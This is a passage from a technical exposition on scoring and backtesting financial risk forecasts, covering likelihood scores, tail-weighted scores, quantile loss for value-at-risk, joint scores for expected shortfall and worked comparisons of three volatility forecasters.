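The best variance under Gaussian NLL is 1, the true value, in every row. However, its estimates become very noisy as the tails grow fatter, and the zeros mark cases in which their usual sampling variance is infinite. The t-based score gives precise estimates in every row, but they may converge to the wrong variance. With five degrees of freedom, the t-based score seems the better choice, since its bias is 5% and the Gaussian estimator needs two and a half times as much data to be as precise. With three degrees of freedom, the t-based estimates converge to about two thirds of the true variance, and more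 data will not remove this bias.

### One bad day

If the forecast volatility is 1% and the return is −8%, the Gaussian NLL is 0.919 + 64/2 = 32.9. A t density with the same variance and six degrees of freedom gives an NLL of 0.758 + 3.5 × log 17 = 10.7. The table compares the two densities on calmer days.

| Return | Gaussian NLL | t₆ NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| −1% | 1.42 | 1.54 |
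| −2% | 2.92 | 3.18 |
| −3% | 5.42 | 4.88 |
| −8% | 32.92 | 10.67 |

The Gaussian loss grows with the square of the return and the t loss only with its logarithm, so a crash raises the average Gaussian loss much more. On the −8% day, C's Gaussian NLL is 21.6, which is 11.3 below A's. A's expected advantage over C is 0.043 a day, so this one day cancels about 262 trading days of it. If both forecasters had used the t density with the same variances, C's NLL that day would have been 1.2 below A's.

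An evaluator should not simply delete such a day. If returns were normal with a volatility of 1%, a −8% return would practically never occur, so its occurrence is strong evidence against A's distribution. But it is weak evidence about which variance forecast was better on the other days. It helps to report the average with and without the most influential days, and to name those days.

If a forecast gives zero density to a return that then occurs, its average NLL is infinite, however well it scores on other days. This can easily happen with forecasts built from past data. Suppose a forecaster smooths the last 250 returns into a density that is zero outside their range. If returns are independent and identically distributed, the next one falls outside that range with probability 2/251, so the first infinite loss will probably occur within a year. Forecasters avoid this by adding a tail whose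 density never reaches zero. The evaluator should ask how they chose the tail, because it will determine the loss on the worst days.

Gaussian NLL has an infinite expected value if the variance of returns is infinite. Even when the variance is finite, very fat tails make the standard errors of differences in Gaussian NLL unreliable, as they do for QLIKE.

### Fitting and evaluating with the same score

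*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) notes that minimising the average NLL over past data is maximum likelihood estimation, and that other proper scores can also serve as estimation criteria. If the model family contains the true distribution, every strictly proper score leads to the true parameters given enough data. Otherwise, each score leads to a different member of the family, so a forecaster who will be judged by NLL has reason to fit the model by minimising NLL too.

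Fitting a model by a given score does not guarantee the best value of that score out of sample. Livieri and Palmari fitted each density under four criteria and scored every model under all four. The criteria included NLL and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with the outcome. Among the normal models, the one fitted by NLL had the lowest NLL, but the one fitted by CRPS had a CRPS of 0.5976, slightly above the 0.5969 of a model fitted by another criterion. Among the t models, the one fitted by NLL had the lowest average on all four scores. These differences are small, and each criterion also determined how the model updated its variance from day to day, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fitting.

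That updating rule can turn one outlier into a long run of bad forecasts. After each return, these models change the logarithm of the variance by an amount proportional to the slope of the score. With Gaussian NLL, this step grows with the square of the ratio of the return to the forecast volatility. When Thailand floated the baht on 2 July 1997, the exchange rate against the dollar moved by 20.77% in a day, and the Gaussian model's annualised volatility reached about 15 million percent. Three models with other combinations of density and criterion peaked between 43% and 50%. An ordinary GARCH model does not explode like this because it adds the squared return to the variance, not to its logarithm. In the GARCH example given earlier, the same move would raise daily volatility from 1% to 6.6%. The failure also depends on the event, since all four models peaked between 65% and 76% around the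 S&P 500's fall of 9.22% on 29 September 2008.

A comparison can also favor models fitted by the same criterion that scores them. Livieri and Palmari call QLIKE with squared returns a "home" rule for models fitted by Gaussian NLL, since the two are the same score. A model fitted by another criterion may estimate a different quantity, and its higher QLIKE then partly reflects that difference.

### How a good average can hide a poor tail

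Average NLL mostly reflects ordinary days, because there are so many of them. Suppose a forecast density has the correct shape but gives the worst 1% of returns a probability of only 0.5%, and spreads the missing 0.5% over all other returns. Compared with the true density, its NLL is higher by log 2, or 0.693, on tail days and lower by 0.005 on other days. Its expected NLL is only 0.002 higher, about a thirtieth of B's excess over A. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 5,100 days, or 20 years, even though the forecast implies half as many tail losses as will occur.

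Using a normal density for fat-tailed returns has a similar effect. If returns follow a t distribution with six degrees of freedom and a forecaster issues a normal density with the right variance, the expected NLL is 0.030 above the minimum, about half of what B loses. The return falls below the forecast's 5% VaR on 4.5% of days, so the forecast looks slightly cautious at that level. But it falls below the 1% VaR on 1.5% of days, and below the 0.1% VaR on 0.46% of days, which is more than four times as often as it should.

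Livieri and Palmari's twelve indices follow this pattern. Losses exceeded the 5% VaR from the normal model fitted by NLL on 5.04% of days, but they exceeded its 1% VaR on 1.91% of days. They exceeded the 1% VaR too often in all twelve markets, from 1.13% of days for Brazil's Bovespa to 2.64% for Australia's ASX 200. A Gaussian GARCH model had the lowest QLIKE in the comparison, and hence the lowest NLL of any normal forecast, but losses still exceeded its 1% VaR on 2.00% of days.

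Switching to the t density with six degrees of freedom reduced exceedances at the 1% level to 1.46% but raised those at the 5% level to 5.39%. Four degrees of freedom reduced exceedances at the 1% level to 1.03%, but four was one of several values tried on the evaluation data, so this does not show that a forecaster would have chosen it in advance.

### Restricting the score to the loss tail

NLL is no longer a proper score if an evaluator who cares about large losses computes it only on days when the return is at or below some threshold u and counts zero on all other days. Amisano and Giacomini had proposed weighting the log score by region in this way. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008) show in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* that such a score favours densities with more probability in the chosen region.

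Suppose a forecaster doubles the true density everywhere below u, the true 5% quantile. The loss on tail days falls by log 2, so the expected loss falls by 0.05 × 0.693 = 0.035. The extra probability must come from returns above u, but the score ignores days with those returns, so taking it from there does not raise the loss. The best strategy is to put all probability below u, which means predicting a tail loss every day. This lowers the expected loss by 0.05 × log 20 = 0.150 relative to the true density.

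Diks and colleagues repair the score by splitting the observation into two steps. The evaluator first learns whether the return is at or below u, and then, if it is, learns its value. Writing F(u) for the probability that the forecast gives to returns at or below u, the three losses are:

| Score | Loss if r ≤ u | Loss if r > u |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted likelihood | −log f(r) | 0 |
| Conditional likelihood | −log [f(r) / F(u)] | 0 |
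| Censored likelihood | −log f(r) | −log [1 − F(u)] |

Conditional likelihood uses only the second step. It measures how well the forecast fits the shape of the tail but not its total probability, so doubling the density below u leaves it unchanged. Censored likelihood uses both steps. Doubling the density still lowers the loss on tail days by 0.693, but it raises the loss on the other 95% of days from −log 0.95 to −log 0.90. Exaggerating the tail therefore now raises the expected loss by 0.95 × 0.054 − 0.05 × 0.693 = 0.017.

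*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) describes censored likelihood as the sum of a log score for the size of returns in the tail and a score for whether a return falls there. A sum of proper scores is proper. Other scores can also be used for whether a return falls in the tail. Holzmann and Klar prove in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) that when any strictly proper score for this event is added to a conditional score, the total is smallest only when the forecast matches the true distribution throughout the tail.

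These are the expected losses of A, B and C with the threshold at the true 5% quantile, −1.645%:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, all returns | 1.419 | 1.477 | 1.462 |
| Weighted likelihood | 0.156 | 0.206 | 0.127 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0.0060 | 0.0105 | 0.0092 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.221 |

Weighted likelihood ranks C first, because a volatility forecast that is too high puts more density in the tail. Censored and conditional likelihood both rank A first. Censored likelihood preserves more than a third of the NLL gap between A and B (0.021 out of 0.058), although it uses the exact return on only one day in twenty. Conditional likelihood preserves less than a tenth of the gap.

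The threshold must be the same for every forecast. If it were each forecaster's own 5% VaR, forecasters would influence which days count. In the example, the expected censored likelihood would then be 0.204 for A, 0.358 for B and 0.111 for C. C would score best because its VaR is so low that the return rarely falls below it, and on all other days the loss is only −log 0.95. Diks and colleagues take the threshold from the empirical quantile of past returns, which moves over time but is common to all models. They also allow a weight that declines gradually from 1 to 0 as the return rises, in case a sharp boundary seems arbitrary.

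### Simulations and the S&P 500

Diks and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 2,000 normal returns and compared the true density with a t density of the same variance and five degrees of freedom. They set the threshold at −2.5, below which the t density is higher than the normal. Weighted likelihood almost always scored the t density higher, although the normal density was the true one. Conditional and censored likelihood scored the normal density higher on average, and censored likelihood separated the two densities more clearly.

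In further simulations, tests based on conditional likelihood lost power as the threshold moved further into the tail, because fewer returns counted. Tests based on censored likelihood kept more of their power, particularly when returns were normal. However, with 500 t-distributed returns and a very low threshold, the censored likelihood test selected the wrong normal density more often than its nominal 5% rate. This happened much less with 2,000 returns.

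The choice of score also changed which forecast was favoured on real data. The same paper compares two GARCH forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns over 5,115 days up to March 2008. They share the same mean and variance equations, but one assumes a t distribution and the other a Laplace distribution. For most periods the estimated t distribution had slightly more than six degrees of freedom, which gives it thinner tails than the Laplace. Weighted likelihood favoured the Laplace forecasts at both the 5% and the 1% threshold. Conditional and censored likelihood favoured the t forecasts, though the evidence from censored likelihood was somewhat weaker.

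The t distribution gave better VaR forecasts. Its exceedance rates were very close to 5% and 1%, while the Laplace distribution produced far too few exceedances. A bank that trusted weighted likelihood would have chosen the Laplace model and held too much capital or hedged too much. The published version, *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* (2011), keeps the conditional and censored scores and the criticism of weighted likelihood.

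### Threshold-weighted CRPS

Censored likelihood needs a density below the threshold, and its loss can be infinite there. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids both problems by using the cumulative distribution F. For the loss tail it is

twCRPS = ∫ from −∞ to u of [F(s) − 1(r ≤ s)]² ds

where 1(r ≤ s) equals 1 if the return is at or below s and 0 otherwise. At every level s below the threshold, the forecast gives a probability that the return will be at or below s, and the score adds up the squared errors of these probabilities. Without the upper limit u, the formula is the ordinary CRPS. It applies directly to historical simulation, whose distribution is a staircase without a density.

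With the threshold again at −1.645%, the expected losses are 0.0203 for A, 0.0206 for B and 0.0212 for C. B ranks ahead of C, the reverse of their order under censored likelihood, because twCRPS depends on differences between probabilities and censored likelihood depends on their ratios. The true tail probability is 5%, compared with 2.0% under B and 9.4% under C. B is closer in percentage points, but it understates the probability by a factor of 2.5, while C overstates it by a factor of 1.9.

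A crash has much less influence on twCRPS than on censored likelihood. On a day with a return of −8%, A's twCRPS is 6.31 and B's is 6.34, while their censored likelihood scores are 32.9 and 50.7. A's advantage on that day equals its expected advantage over about half a year under twCRPS and more than three years under censored likelihood. An evaluator who fears that one event will decide the comparison may prefer twCRPS, but it is too lenient for someone whose main concern is a model that treats crashes as nearly impossible.

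### Does censoring separate risk models better?

In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) extend censoring from NLL to other scores. They replace every return outside the region of interest with a single value, move the forecast probability outside the region to that same value, and then apply the original score. This gives censored likelihood when the score is NLL, and exactly the twCRPS when the score is CRPS and the region is a single tail.

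They also prove that censored likelihood yields the most powerful test between two fully specified tail densities when the distribution outside the tail is unspecified. No other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the alternative more often. Conditional likelihood lacks this property. The theorem assumes that one of the two densities is true in the tail, but a risk manager usually compares models that are both wrong. In that case there is generally no most powerful test, so they turn to data.

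The paper's main risk-management application uses 6,777 daily S&P 500 returns from 1996 to 2022. It compares six forecasting methods, which pair each of three GARCH-type volatility models with a normal or a t distribution and are estimated on a rolling window of 1,000 days. Forecasts of the left tail are evaluated with four scores (NLL, CRPS and two others) at six thresholds, from the 1% to the 25% quantile of the returns in the window, which makes 24 comparisons at each forecast horizon. Each comparison yields a model confidence set, which is found by starting with all six methods and dropping those that perform significantly worse until the rest are statistically indistinguishable. A smaller set means the score separated the methods more clearly.

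For forecasts one day ahead, the set from the censored score was strictly smaller than the set from the conditional score in 18 of the 24 comparisons and larger in only one. On average, the conditional sets contained 2.38 times as many methods. Much of this advantage arises because conditional scores discard the tail probability. Adding a separate score for that probability, as Holzmann and Klar recommend, reduced the ratio to 1.20, and the censored set was then strictly smaller in 9 comparisons. For forecasts five days ahead, the ratio was 1.29 without the added score and about 1.1 with it.

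A second application jointly forecasts two US sector funds, one for energy and one for financial companies. Adding a logarithmic score for the tail event lowered the one-day-ahead ratio from 1.20 to 0.98, which removed the advantage of censoring. For NLL, the two methods are then identical, because conditional likelihood plus a log score for the tail event is censored likelihood.

A small confidence set is useful only if it keeps the best method, and with real returns nobody knows which method that is. In the paper's simulations, where the truth is known, tests using censored scores had competitive power throughout. For NLL, censored likelihood is a simple choice in practice because the only extra number it needs, compared with conditional likelihood, is the probability each forecast gave to the tail on days when the return is above the threshold.

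## Quantile loss for value-at-risk, alone and with expected shortfall

Likelihood scores and the threshold-weighted CRPS need a forecast distribution, or at least its tail. Many banks and risk systems report only one number from that tail, the VaR. An evaluator can score this number directly against the return with the quantile loss. If r is the return, v the VaR forecast and a the VaR level, the loss is

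- (a − 1) × (r − v) if r is at or below v
- a × (r − v) if r is above v

The loss is never negative, because a − 1 and r − v are both negative on exceedance days. It is zero only when the return equals the VaR.

At the 1% level, the loss is 0.99 for each percentage point by which the return falls below the VaR and 0.01 for each point by which it stays above. With A's VaR of −2.33%, the loss is 0.667 for a return of −3%, 0.023 for a return of zero and 0.073 for a gain of 5%. Large gains raise the loss but do not affect a comparison, because on days without an exceedance the return adds the same amount, a × r, to every forecaster's loss.

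### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Suppose a forecaster raises the VaR by a tiny amount. The loss falls by a times that amount on days when the return is above the VaR, and rises by 1 − a times that amount on the other days. If F(v) is the probability of a return at or below v, the slope of the expected loss is

(1 − a) × F(v) − a × (1 − F(v)) = F(v) − a

The slope is negative when v is below the true quantile and positive when v is above it, so the expected loss is smallest where F(v) = a. Returns above the 1% quantile are 99 times as common as returns below it, and the 99-to-1 weights offset this imbalance. With equal weights, the best forecast would be the median.

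For normal returns with mean zero and volatility 1%, the expected loss is −a × v + v × Φ(v) + φ(v), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% VaR | −2.33% | −1.86% | −2.91% |
| Days with an exceedance | 1.00% | 3.14% | 0.18% |
| Expected quantile loss | 0.0267 | 0.0308 | 0.0296 |

Because C's VaR is lower than A's, its quantile loss is 0.0058 higher than A's on every day when the return is above A's VaR, and 0.576 lower on every day when the return is below C's own VaR. Days of the second kind are too rare for the reductions to offset the increases. B has the opposite problem, because its loss is 0.0047 lower than A's on most days but 0.461 higher whenever the return is below A's VaR.

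Quantile loss needs a lot of data to distinguish between forecasts. A's expected advantage over B reaches twice its standard error after about 750 trading days, and its advantage over C after about 550. Separating B from C would take about 19,000 trading days, or 75 years. Gaussian NLL needs only about 190 days to separate A from B and 140 to separate A from C, because it uses the size of every return to judge the volatility.

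Real comparisons are often as inconclusive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting*, compared six volatility models on eight stock indices from January 2020 to May 2026. Four of the models use a small neural network to learn the shape of the return distribution, and the other two assume a normal or a t distribution. For each index, the study computed a model confidence set from the quantile loss at the 2.5% level. Even with more than 1,500 forecasts per index, this eliminated few models. The t model stayed in the set for all eight indices, four other models for seven, and the last for five.

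### What the average loss should be

Holzmann and Eulert show that the expected quantile loss at the true quantile depends on expected shortfall:

expected loss = a × (mean return − ES)

The first part of the loss, a × (r − v), averages a × (mean − v). Exceedance days add v − r, which averages v − ES on those days. Since they make up a fraction a of all days, they add a × (v − ES) to the average loss. The v terms cancel, leaving a × (mean − ES). For A, the 1% ES is −2.665%, so with a mean of zero the average loss is 0.01 × 2.665 = 0.0267.

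Dividing the loss by a and subtracting the return therefore gives a score whose average, for a correct VaR, is the size of the ES in percent. Holzmann and Eulert used this score to measure the value of information. They simulated a GARCH process with a long-run variance of 1 and compared a forecaster who knows each day's variance with one who knows only the long-run distribution. Knowing each day's variance reduced the average score by 31% at the 1% level, from 3.63 to 2.51, and by 15% at the 5% level. For 66-day returns, the reduction at the 1% level was only 2% and was not statistically significant even in 100,000 simulated observations, because knowing today's variance helps little in forecasting the next 66 days.

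The identity does not hold when the VaR forecast is wrong. The expected loss divided by 0.01 is 3.08 for B, which forecasts an ES of −2.13%, and 2.96 for C, which forecasts an ES of −3.33%. Both values exceed the true 2.665 because any error in the VaR raises the expected loss.

For normal returns with mean zero, the identity becomes a quick sanity check:

expected loss = volatility × φ(quantile of the standard normal)

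With a volatility of 1%, a correct forecast has an expected loss of 0.0267 at the 1% level, 0.0584 at the 2.5% level and 0.1031 at the 5% level. If volatility changes over time, the evaluator multiplies these figures by average volatility. Fat tails raise the expected loss somewhat. For a t distribution with six degrees of freedom and the same volatility, it is 0.0329 at the 1% level, about a quarter higher.

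In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the average losses for the S&P 500 at the 2.5% level are between 0.0825 and 0.0844. Dividing them by 0.0584 gives a daily volatility of about 1.4%, which is plausible for fat-tailed returns in a period that includes the March 2020 crash.

### Three coding errors

Quantile loss takes only a few lines of code, but it is easy to get wrong. The table gives the expected losses that three common mistakes produce at the 1% level.

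| Code | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0267 | 0.0308 | 0.0296 |
| Sign of the loss reversed | −0.0267 | −0.0308 | −0.0296 |
| Level 0.99 instead of 0.01 | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.88 |
| VaR entered as a positive number, returns as gains | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.88 |

All three mistakes rank B first, even though it understates risk. A reversed sign is easy to spot because the correct loss is never negative. The other two mistakes make A's average about 87 times too large, which the sanity check will reveal. Their averages are identical here because normal returns are symmetric around zero, but their exceedance rates differ. Swapping the level leaves A's rate at 1%, whereas using a positive VaR produces "exceedances" on 99% of days.

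The last two mistakes often come from copying a formula written for the other convention. Nolde and Ziegel count losses as positive and use level 0.99, which is correct if the code changes the sign of both returns and VaR. Their formula also leaves out a term that depends only on the return, and Holzmann and Eulert divide theirs by *a*. These versions rank forecasts identically over the same days, but their averages are not comparable across papers.

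### A crash day

On a day with a return of −8%, the quantile loss is 5.62 for A, 6.08 for B and 5.04 for C. Their Gaussian NLLs that day are 32.9, 50.7 and 21.6. If the return were −16%, A's quantile loss would rise to 13.5 and its NLL to 128.9, because quantile loss grows linearly with the size of the return and NLL grows with its square.

A comparison of two forecasts depends mainly on the difference between their losses, and for quantile loss this difference stops growing once the return is below both VaRs. C's quantile loss is 0.576 lower than A's at returns of both −8% and −16%, while its advantage in Gaussian NLL rises from 11.3 to 45.9. A single extreme return therefore cannot dominate a comparison of quantile losses just because of its size.

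One crash can still matter a great deal because the expected gaps are so small. The 0.576 that C gains on the crash day cancels about 195 trading days of A's expected advantage, not far below the 262 days under Gaussian NLL. A drawback of the constant gap is that two VaR models with the same exceedances and similar VaRs receive similar scores, even if one has been used to hide positions that lose far more when losses exceed the VaR.

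### Other consistent losses for a quantile

Quantile loss is one member of a class. Gneiting shows that, under regularity conditions, the consistent losses for a quantile all have the form

loss = (1(r ≤ v) − a) × (G(v) − G(r))

where G is an increasing function and 1(r ≤ v) equals 1 on exceedance days and 0 otherwise. The ordinary quantile loss uses G(v) = v. The form works because an increasing function preserves the order of returns, so the quantile of G(r) is G applied to the quantile of r. The slope of the expected loss becomes G′(v) × (F(v) − a), which is still zero at the true quantile.

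G determines how much an error costs at different depths of the tail. These are the amounts by which the expected losses of B and C exceed A's under three choices:

| G(v) | B | C | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.0042 | 0.0030 | C |
| −log(−v) | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | C |
| v³/3 | 0.0168 | 0.0215 | B |

The cubic choice puts more weight on errors deep in the tail, where C's forecast lies, and so reverses the ranking of B and C. A remains first in every row.

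*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that every consistent quantile loss is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ. The elementary score is 1 − a if the VaR forecast is above θ but the return is not, a if the return is above θ but the forecast is not, and zero otherwise. A forecast that does better at every threshold is better under every consistent loss. B's expected score is worse than A's only for thresholds between −2.33% and −1.86%, and C's is worse than A's only for thresholds between −2.91% and −2.33%. Neither B nor C dominates the other, so their ranking depends on how G weights the two ranges.

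The choice can therefore matter when both forecasts are wrong and, like B and C, err in opposite directions. According to Nolde and Ziegel, one forecast almost never dominated another in the data examples of *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*.

A practical advantage of the logarithmic G is that loss differences do not change when returns and forecasts are multiplied by the same factor. Under ordinary quantile loss, doubling both the return and the VaR doubles the loss, so turbulent periods get more weight. In Zhao and colleagues' S&P 500 data, the first half of 2020 accounted for about 8% of the days but nearly a fifth of the best model's total loss. Nolde and Ziegel use both losses. The logarithmic version requires every VaR forecast to be negative, and a VaR very close to zero can distort the average, as a tiny variance forecast does under QLIKE. Ordinary quantile loss is a reasonable default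 because it is in the same units as the return and readers can check its level. An evaluator who prefers another G should choose it before seeing the results.

### Why expected shortfall cannot be scored alone

VaR does not measure how far returns fall beyond it, so an evaluator may also want to score expected shortfall (ES), which here is the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. No loss for ES alone is strictly consistent, and the coin-toss argument that rules out such a loss for variance also applies to ES.

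- Portfolio P returns −4% on 2% of days and zero otherwise, so its ES is −4%.
- Portfolio Q returns −8% on 0.5% of days and zero otherwise. Half of its worst 1% is −8% and half is zero, so its ES is also −4%.

A strictly consistent loss would have to be lowest on average at a forecast of −4% for both portfolios, and therefore also for a bank that holds P or Q depending on a fair coin toss. But that bank returns −8% on 0.25% of days and −4% on 1% of days. Its worst 1% of days are all the −8% days and three quarters of the −4% days, so its ES is −5%.

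The trouble arises because P and Q have different VaRs (−4% and zero), so mixing them changes which outcomes count as the worst 1%. With a known VaR the problem disappears, because ES is then the mean of an adjusted return:

adjusted return = v + 1(r ≤ v) × (r − v) / a

The adjusted return equals the VaR forecast, v, on days without an exceedance. On exceedance days, it equals v minus a multiple of the amount by which the return falls below v. At the 1% level, that multiple is 100. If v is the true VaR, the mean of the adjusted return is the ES, and means are elicitable.

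### How the pair is scored

The joint losses that Fissler and Ziegel derived in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* build on this fact. Write e for the ES forecast and T for minus the adjusted return. T also equals the quantile loss divided by a, minus the return, so it is the score that Holzmann and Eulert used. The family is

joint loss = (1(r ≤ v) − a) × (G₁(v) − G₁(r)) + G₂(e) × (e + T) − H(e)

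where G₁ is increasing or constant, G₂ is positive and increasing, and H is an antiderivative of G₂. The first term is a consistent loss for VaR, and an evaluator can leave it out by making G₁ constant.

For any fixed e, the VaR forecast enters the rest of the formula only through T, and expected T is smallest at the true VaR, where it equals −ES. At the true VaR, the expected loss is G₂(e) × (e − ES) − H(e), and its slope in e is G₂′(e) × (e − ES). The slope is negative when e is below the true ES and positive when e is above it, so the expected loss is smallest at e = ES.

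Patton and colleagues recommend the choice G₁ = 0 and G₂(e) = −1/e, which gives

FZ0 = log(−e) + T/(−e) − 1

This is QLIKE with the size of the ES forecast in place of the variance forecast and T in place of the proxy. If VaR and ES are always negative, it is the only member of the family, apart from rescaling and added constants, whose loss differences do not change when returns and forecasts are multiplied by the same factor. If VaR can be positive, one more parameter is free, and its value may change the ranking of imperfect models.

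### The asymmetric-Laplace score

James Taylor reached nearly the same loss in 2019 by a different route. He used the negative log-likelihood of the asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose density peaks at the VaR and falls exponentially on both sides at different rates. Written with the quantile loss, the score is

AL = log(−e) − log(1 − a) + quantile loss / (a × (−e))

AL works even if returns do not follow this distribution, just as QLIKE works even if they are not normal. AL differs from FZ0 by a constant and the term r/(−e). If the mean return is zero, this term averages zero, so the expected difference in score between two forecasts is the same under AL and FZ0. AL is convenient because, once the quantile loss has been computed, the only other input is the ES forecast.

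With the 1% ES implied by each forecaster's normal distribution, the expected scores are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES forecast | −2.67% | −2.13% | −3.33% |
| log(−e) − log(1 − a) | 0.990 | 0.767 | 1.213 |
| Quantile loss / (a × (−e)) | 1.000 | 1.446 | 0.889 |
| AL score | 1.990 | 2.213 | 2.102 |

A is first and C is again ahead of B. Most of the differences come from VaR. B's score exceeds A's by 0.223, of which 0.196 comes from the error in VaR and 0.027 from the error in ES. For C the two parts are 0.089 and 0.023. To compare the ES forecasts of two models, an evaluator should therefore also compute the score with the same VaR for both.

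Liu and Luger (2026), in *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns*, subtract the forecast mean from e wherever e appears in the score. Without this correction, the ES forecast that scores best on average is the true ES minus the mean. A daily mean of 0.05% would shift the forecast by 0.05 percentage points, or about 2% of the ES in the example. The shift could be substantial for monthly returns.

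Joint scores are more sensitive to crashes than quantile loss because ES is an average that depends on the size of the worst returns. On the −8% day, the AL score is 211.7 for A and 152.5 for C. This difference of 59 cancels the advantage A would be expected to build up over about 530 trading days, or more than two years. A larger crash would widen the gap further, so evaluators should report how much the ranking depends on the worst few days.

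Checking that the ES forecast is negative and no higher than the VaR forecast prevents most errors. Entering ES as a positive number makes the logarithm undefined, so the program fails visibly. This is safer than quantile loss, which would return a plausible-looking average for a VaR forecast with the wrong sign.

Adding ES can change which model ranks first. Liu and Luger compared 28 models on eight stock indices, with 4,106 daily forecasts for each index. Their own model bases volatility on the distance between two quantiles and lets it respond differently to gains and losses. At the 1% level, it had the best average rank under quantile loss but came second under the AL score, behind a GARCH-type model with a skewed t distribution. Both models stayed in the 90% confidence set for every index under the AL score. At the 2.5% and 5% levels, Liu and Luger's model ranked first under both losses.

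Zhao and colleagues found a sharper contrast between the joint score and likelihood. One of their neural models had the lowest AL score at the 2.5% level on six of the eight indices, but the confidence set based on NLL excluded it on all eight. The model estimates the shape of the distribution in a short first step and then keeps it fixed. Its density fitted ordinary days poorly, which raises NLL a lot but barely affects a score for the lower tail.

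### Backtesting expected shortfall

Joint scores compare forecasts with each other, and Fissler and colleagues use them in a three-zone comparative test. A bank may also need to know whether a single series of ES forecasts is acceptable on its own, especially now that regulators base capital requirements on ES.

The oldest widely used test, by Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey in 2000, uses only exceedance days. For each one, it subtracts the ES forecast from the return and divides the result by the volatility forecast. If the forecasts are correct, these residuals average zero. A negative average means that losses on exceedance days were larger than forecast, on average.

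Forecast B shows a weakness of this test. B's ES is −2.13% while the true ES is −2.67%, so B understates it by a fifth. But B's VaR is also too close to zero, so its exceedance days include many with mild losses, and the average return on exceedance days is −2.25%. The average residual is only −0.15, which over 1,000 days is slightly less than two standard errors from zero, but the number of exceedances, about 31 instead of 10, is overwhelming evidence against B. An ES backtest based on exceedance days should therefore be used together with a test of the VaR.

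Nolde and Ziegel combine the two by testing whether the exceedance rate equals a and whether the adjusted return equals the ES forecast on average. They can also weight each day by information available the day before. McNeil and Frey's test is approximately a special case. B's adjusted returns average −3.08%, far below its ES forecast of −2.13%, so Nolde and Ziegel's test detects the problem more clearly. But part of the gap comes from B's VaR, because any error in the VaR lowers the average adjusted return. A wrong VaR can therefore make a correct ES forecast look too optimistic.

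#### Monitoring as the data arrive

Most ES backtests assume a sample of fixed length. A supervisor who repeats such a test every day and stops at the first rejection will raise far too many false alarms. Sequential tests solve this with a betting scheme. On each day the tester computes

e-statistic = (v − r) / (a × (v − e)) on exceedance days, and 0 otherwise

The e-statistic is the actual shortfall below the VaR divided by the average shortfall that the forecasts imply. Its expected value is at most 1 if the VaR is correct and the ES forecast does not understate risk. It averages 1 for A, 4.5 for B and 0.12 for C. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and each day stakes a fraction of it on the e-statistic. If the forecasts are sound, the capital has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however often the tester checks.

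The guarantee requires a correct VaR, but banks may report only ES. An estimated VaR is not a valid substitute, because any error in it raises the expected e-statistic above 1 even when the ES is correct. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, compute the capital for every VaR path that a GARCH-type model with an autoregressive mean could produce and keep the lowest, so they reject only when the evidence is strong enough for all of these paths.

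They tested the method on simulated losses with a 2.5% ES forecast that was 10% too small, and counted a detection when the capital reached 5. With normal losses, the method detected the problem in 22% of samples within 250 days and in 73% within 1,000 days. With losses from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it did so in only 5% and 17%. When the ES forecast was correct, the false alarm rate within 1,000 days was at most 4%, well under the guaranteed limit of 20%. A sequential test that was given the true VaR performed similarly, detecting 80% of the normal cases and 12% of the fat-tailed ones within 1,000 days. When losses have fat tails, even four years of data are usually not enough to reveal a 10% understatement of ES. The method also depends on its GARCH-type model for the VaR being right.

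#### Models with many predictors

Forecasters who estimate ES from dozens of variables may use methods such as the lasso, which shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors towards zero. These methods bias the forecasts, so a conventional backtest can reject a model whose form is correct, even on new data. Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026), in *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*, propose a correction that leaves the forecasts unchanged.

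Their test uses the adjusted return minus the ES forecast, a difference that small errors in the VaR hardly affect on average. It checks whether this difference is related to a variable that the forecaster may have neglected. The test first regresses that variable on all the predictors in the ES model and keeps only the unexplained part, so that small errors in the model's coefficients do not affect the result, to a first approximation. In simulations, conventional tests could reject correct forecasts far too often, while the corrected tests generally stayed closer to their nominal rejection rate.

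Du and colleagues applied the test to economic growth in the G7 countries, using 64 possible predictors. Here ES is the average growth rate in the worst outcomes. For the United States, the lasso added no financial variables to an ES model based on past growth alone. The backtest still rejected that model in the direction of some financial variables, even after a correction for testing several of them. The lasso keeps a variable only if it appears to improve the forecast enough to outweigh the penalty for including it, so a variable it leaves out may still be related to the tail.

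## Losses that charge more for underestimating risk

Under the scores described so far, the true variance, quantile or distribution has the lowest expected loss. Risk managers often start from the consequences of an error instead. A bank that underestimates risk may run out of capital, while one that overestimates it merely earns less than it could. A loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily would reflect this difference, but the true value may then no longer be the best forecast.

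### Asymmetric losses for variance forecasts

Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive the best forecast under two such losses. For an outcome x and a forecast h, they are

- LINEX: exp(a(x − h)) − a(x − h) − 1
- Lin-lin: p × (x − h) if the outcome is above the forecast, and q × (h − x) otherwise

With a positive a, the LINEX loss grows exponentially when the forecast is too low and roughly linearly when it is too high. For a = 0.25, the loss is 0.72 for a forecast that is 4 too low and 0.37 for one that is 4 too high.

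Setting the slope of the expected LINEX loss to zero gives

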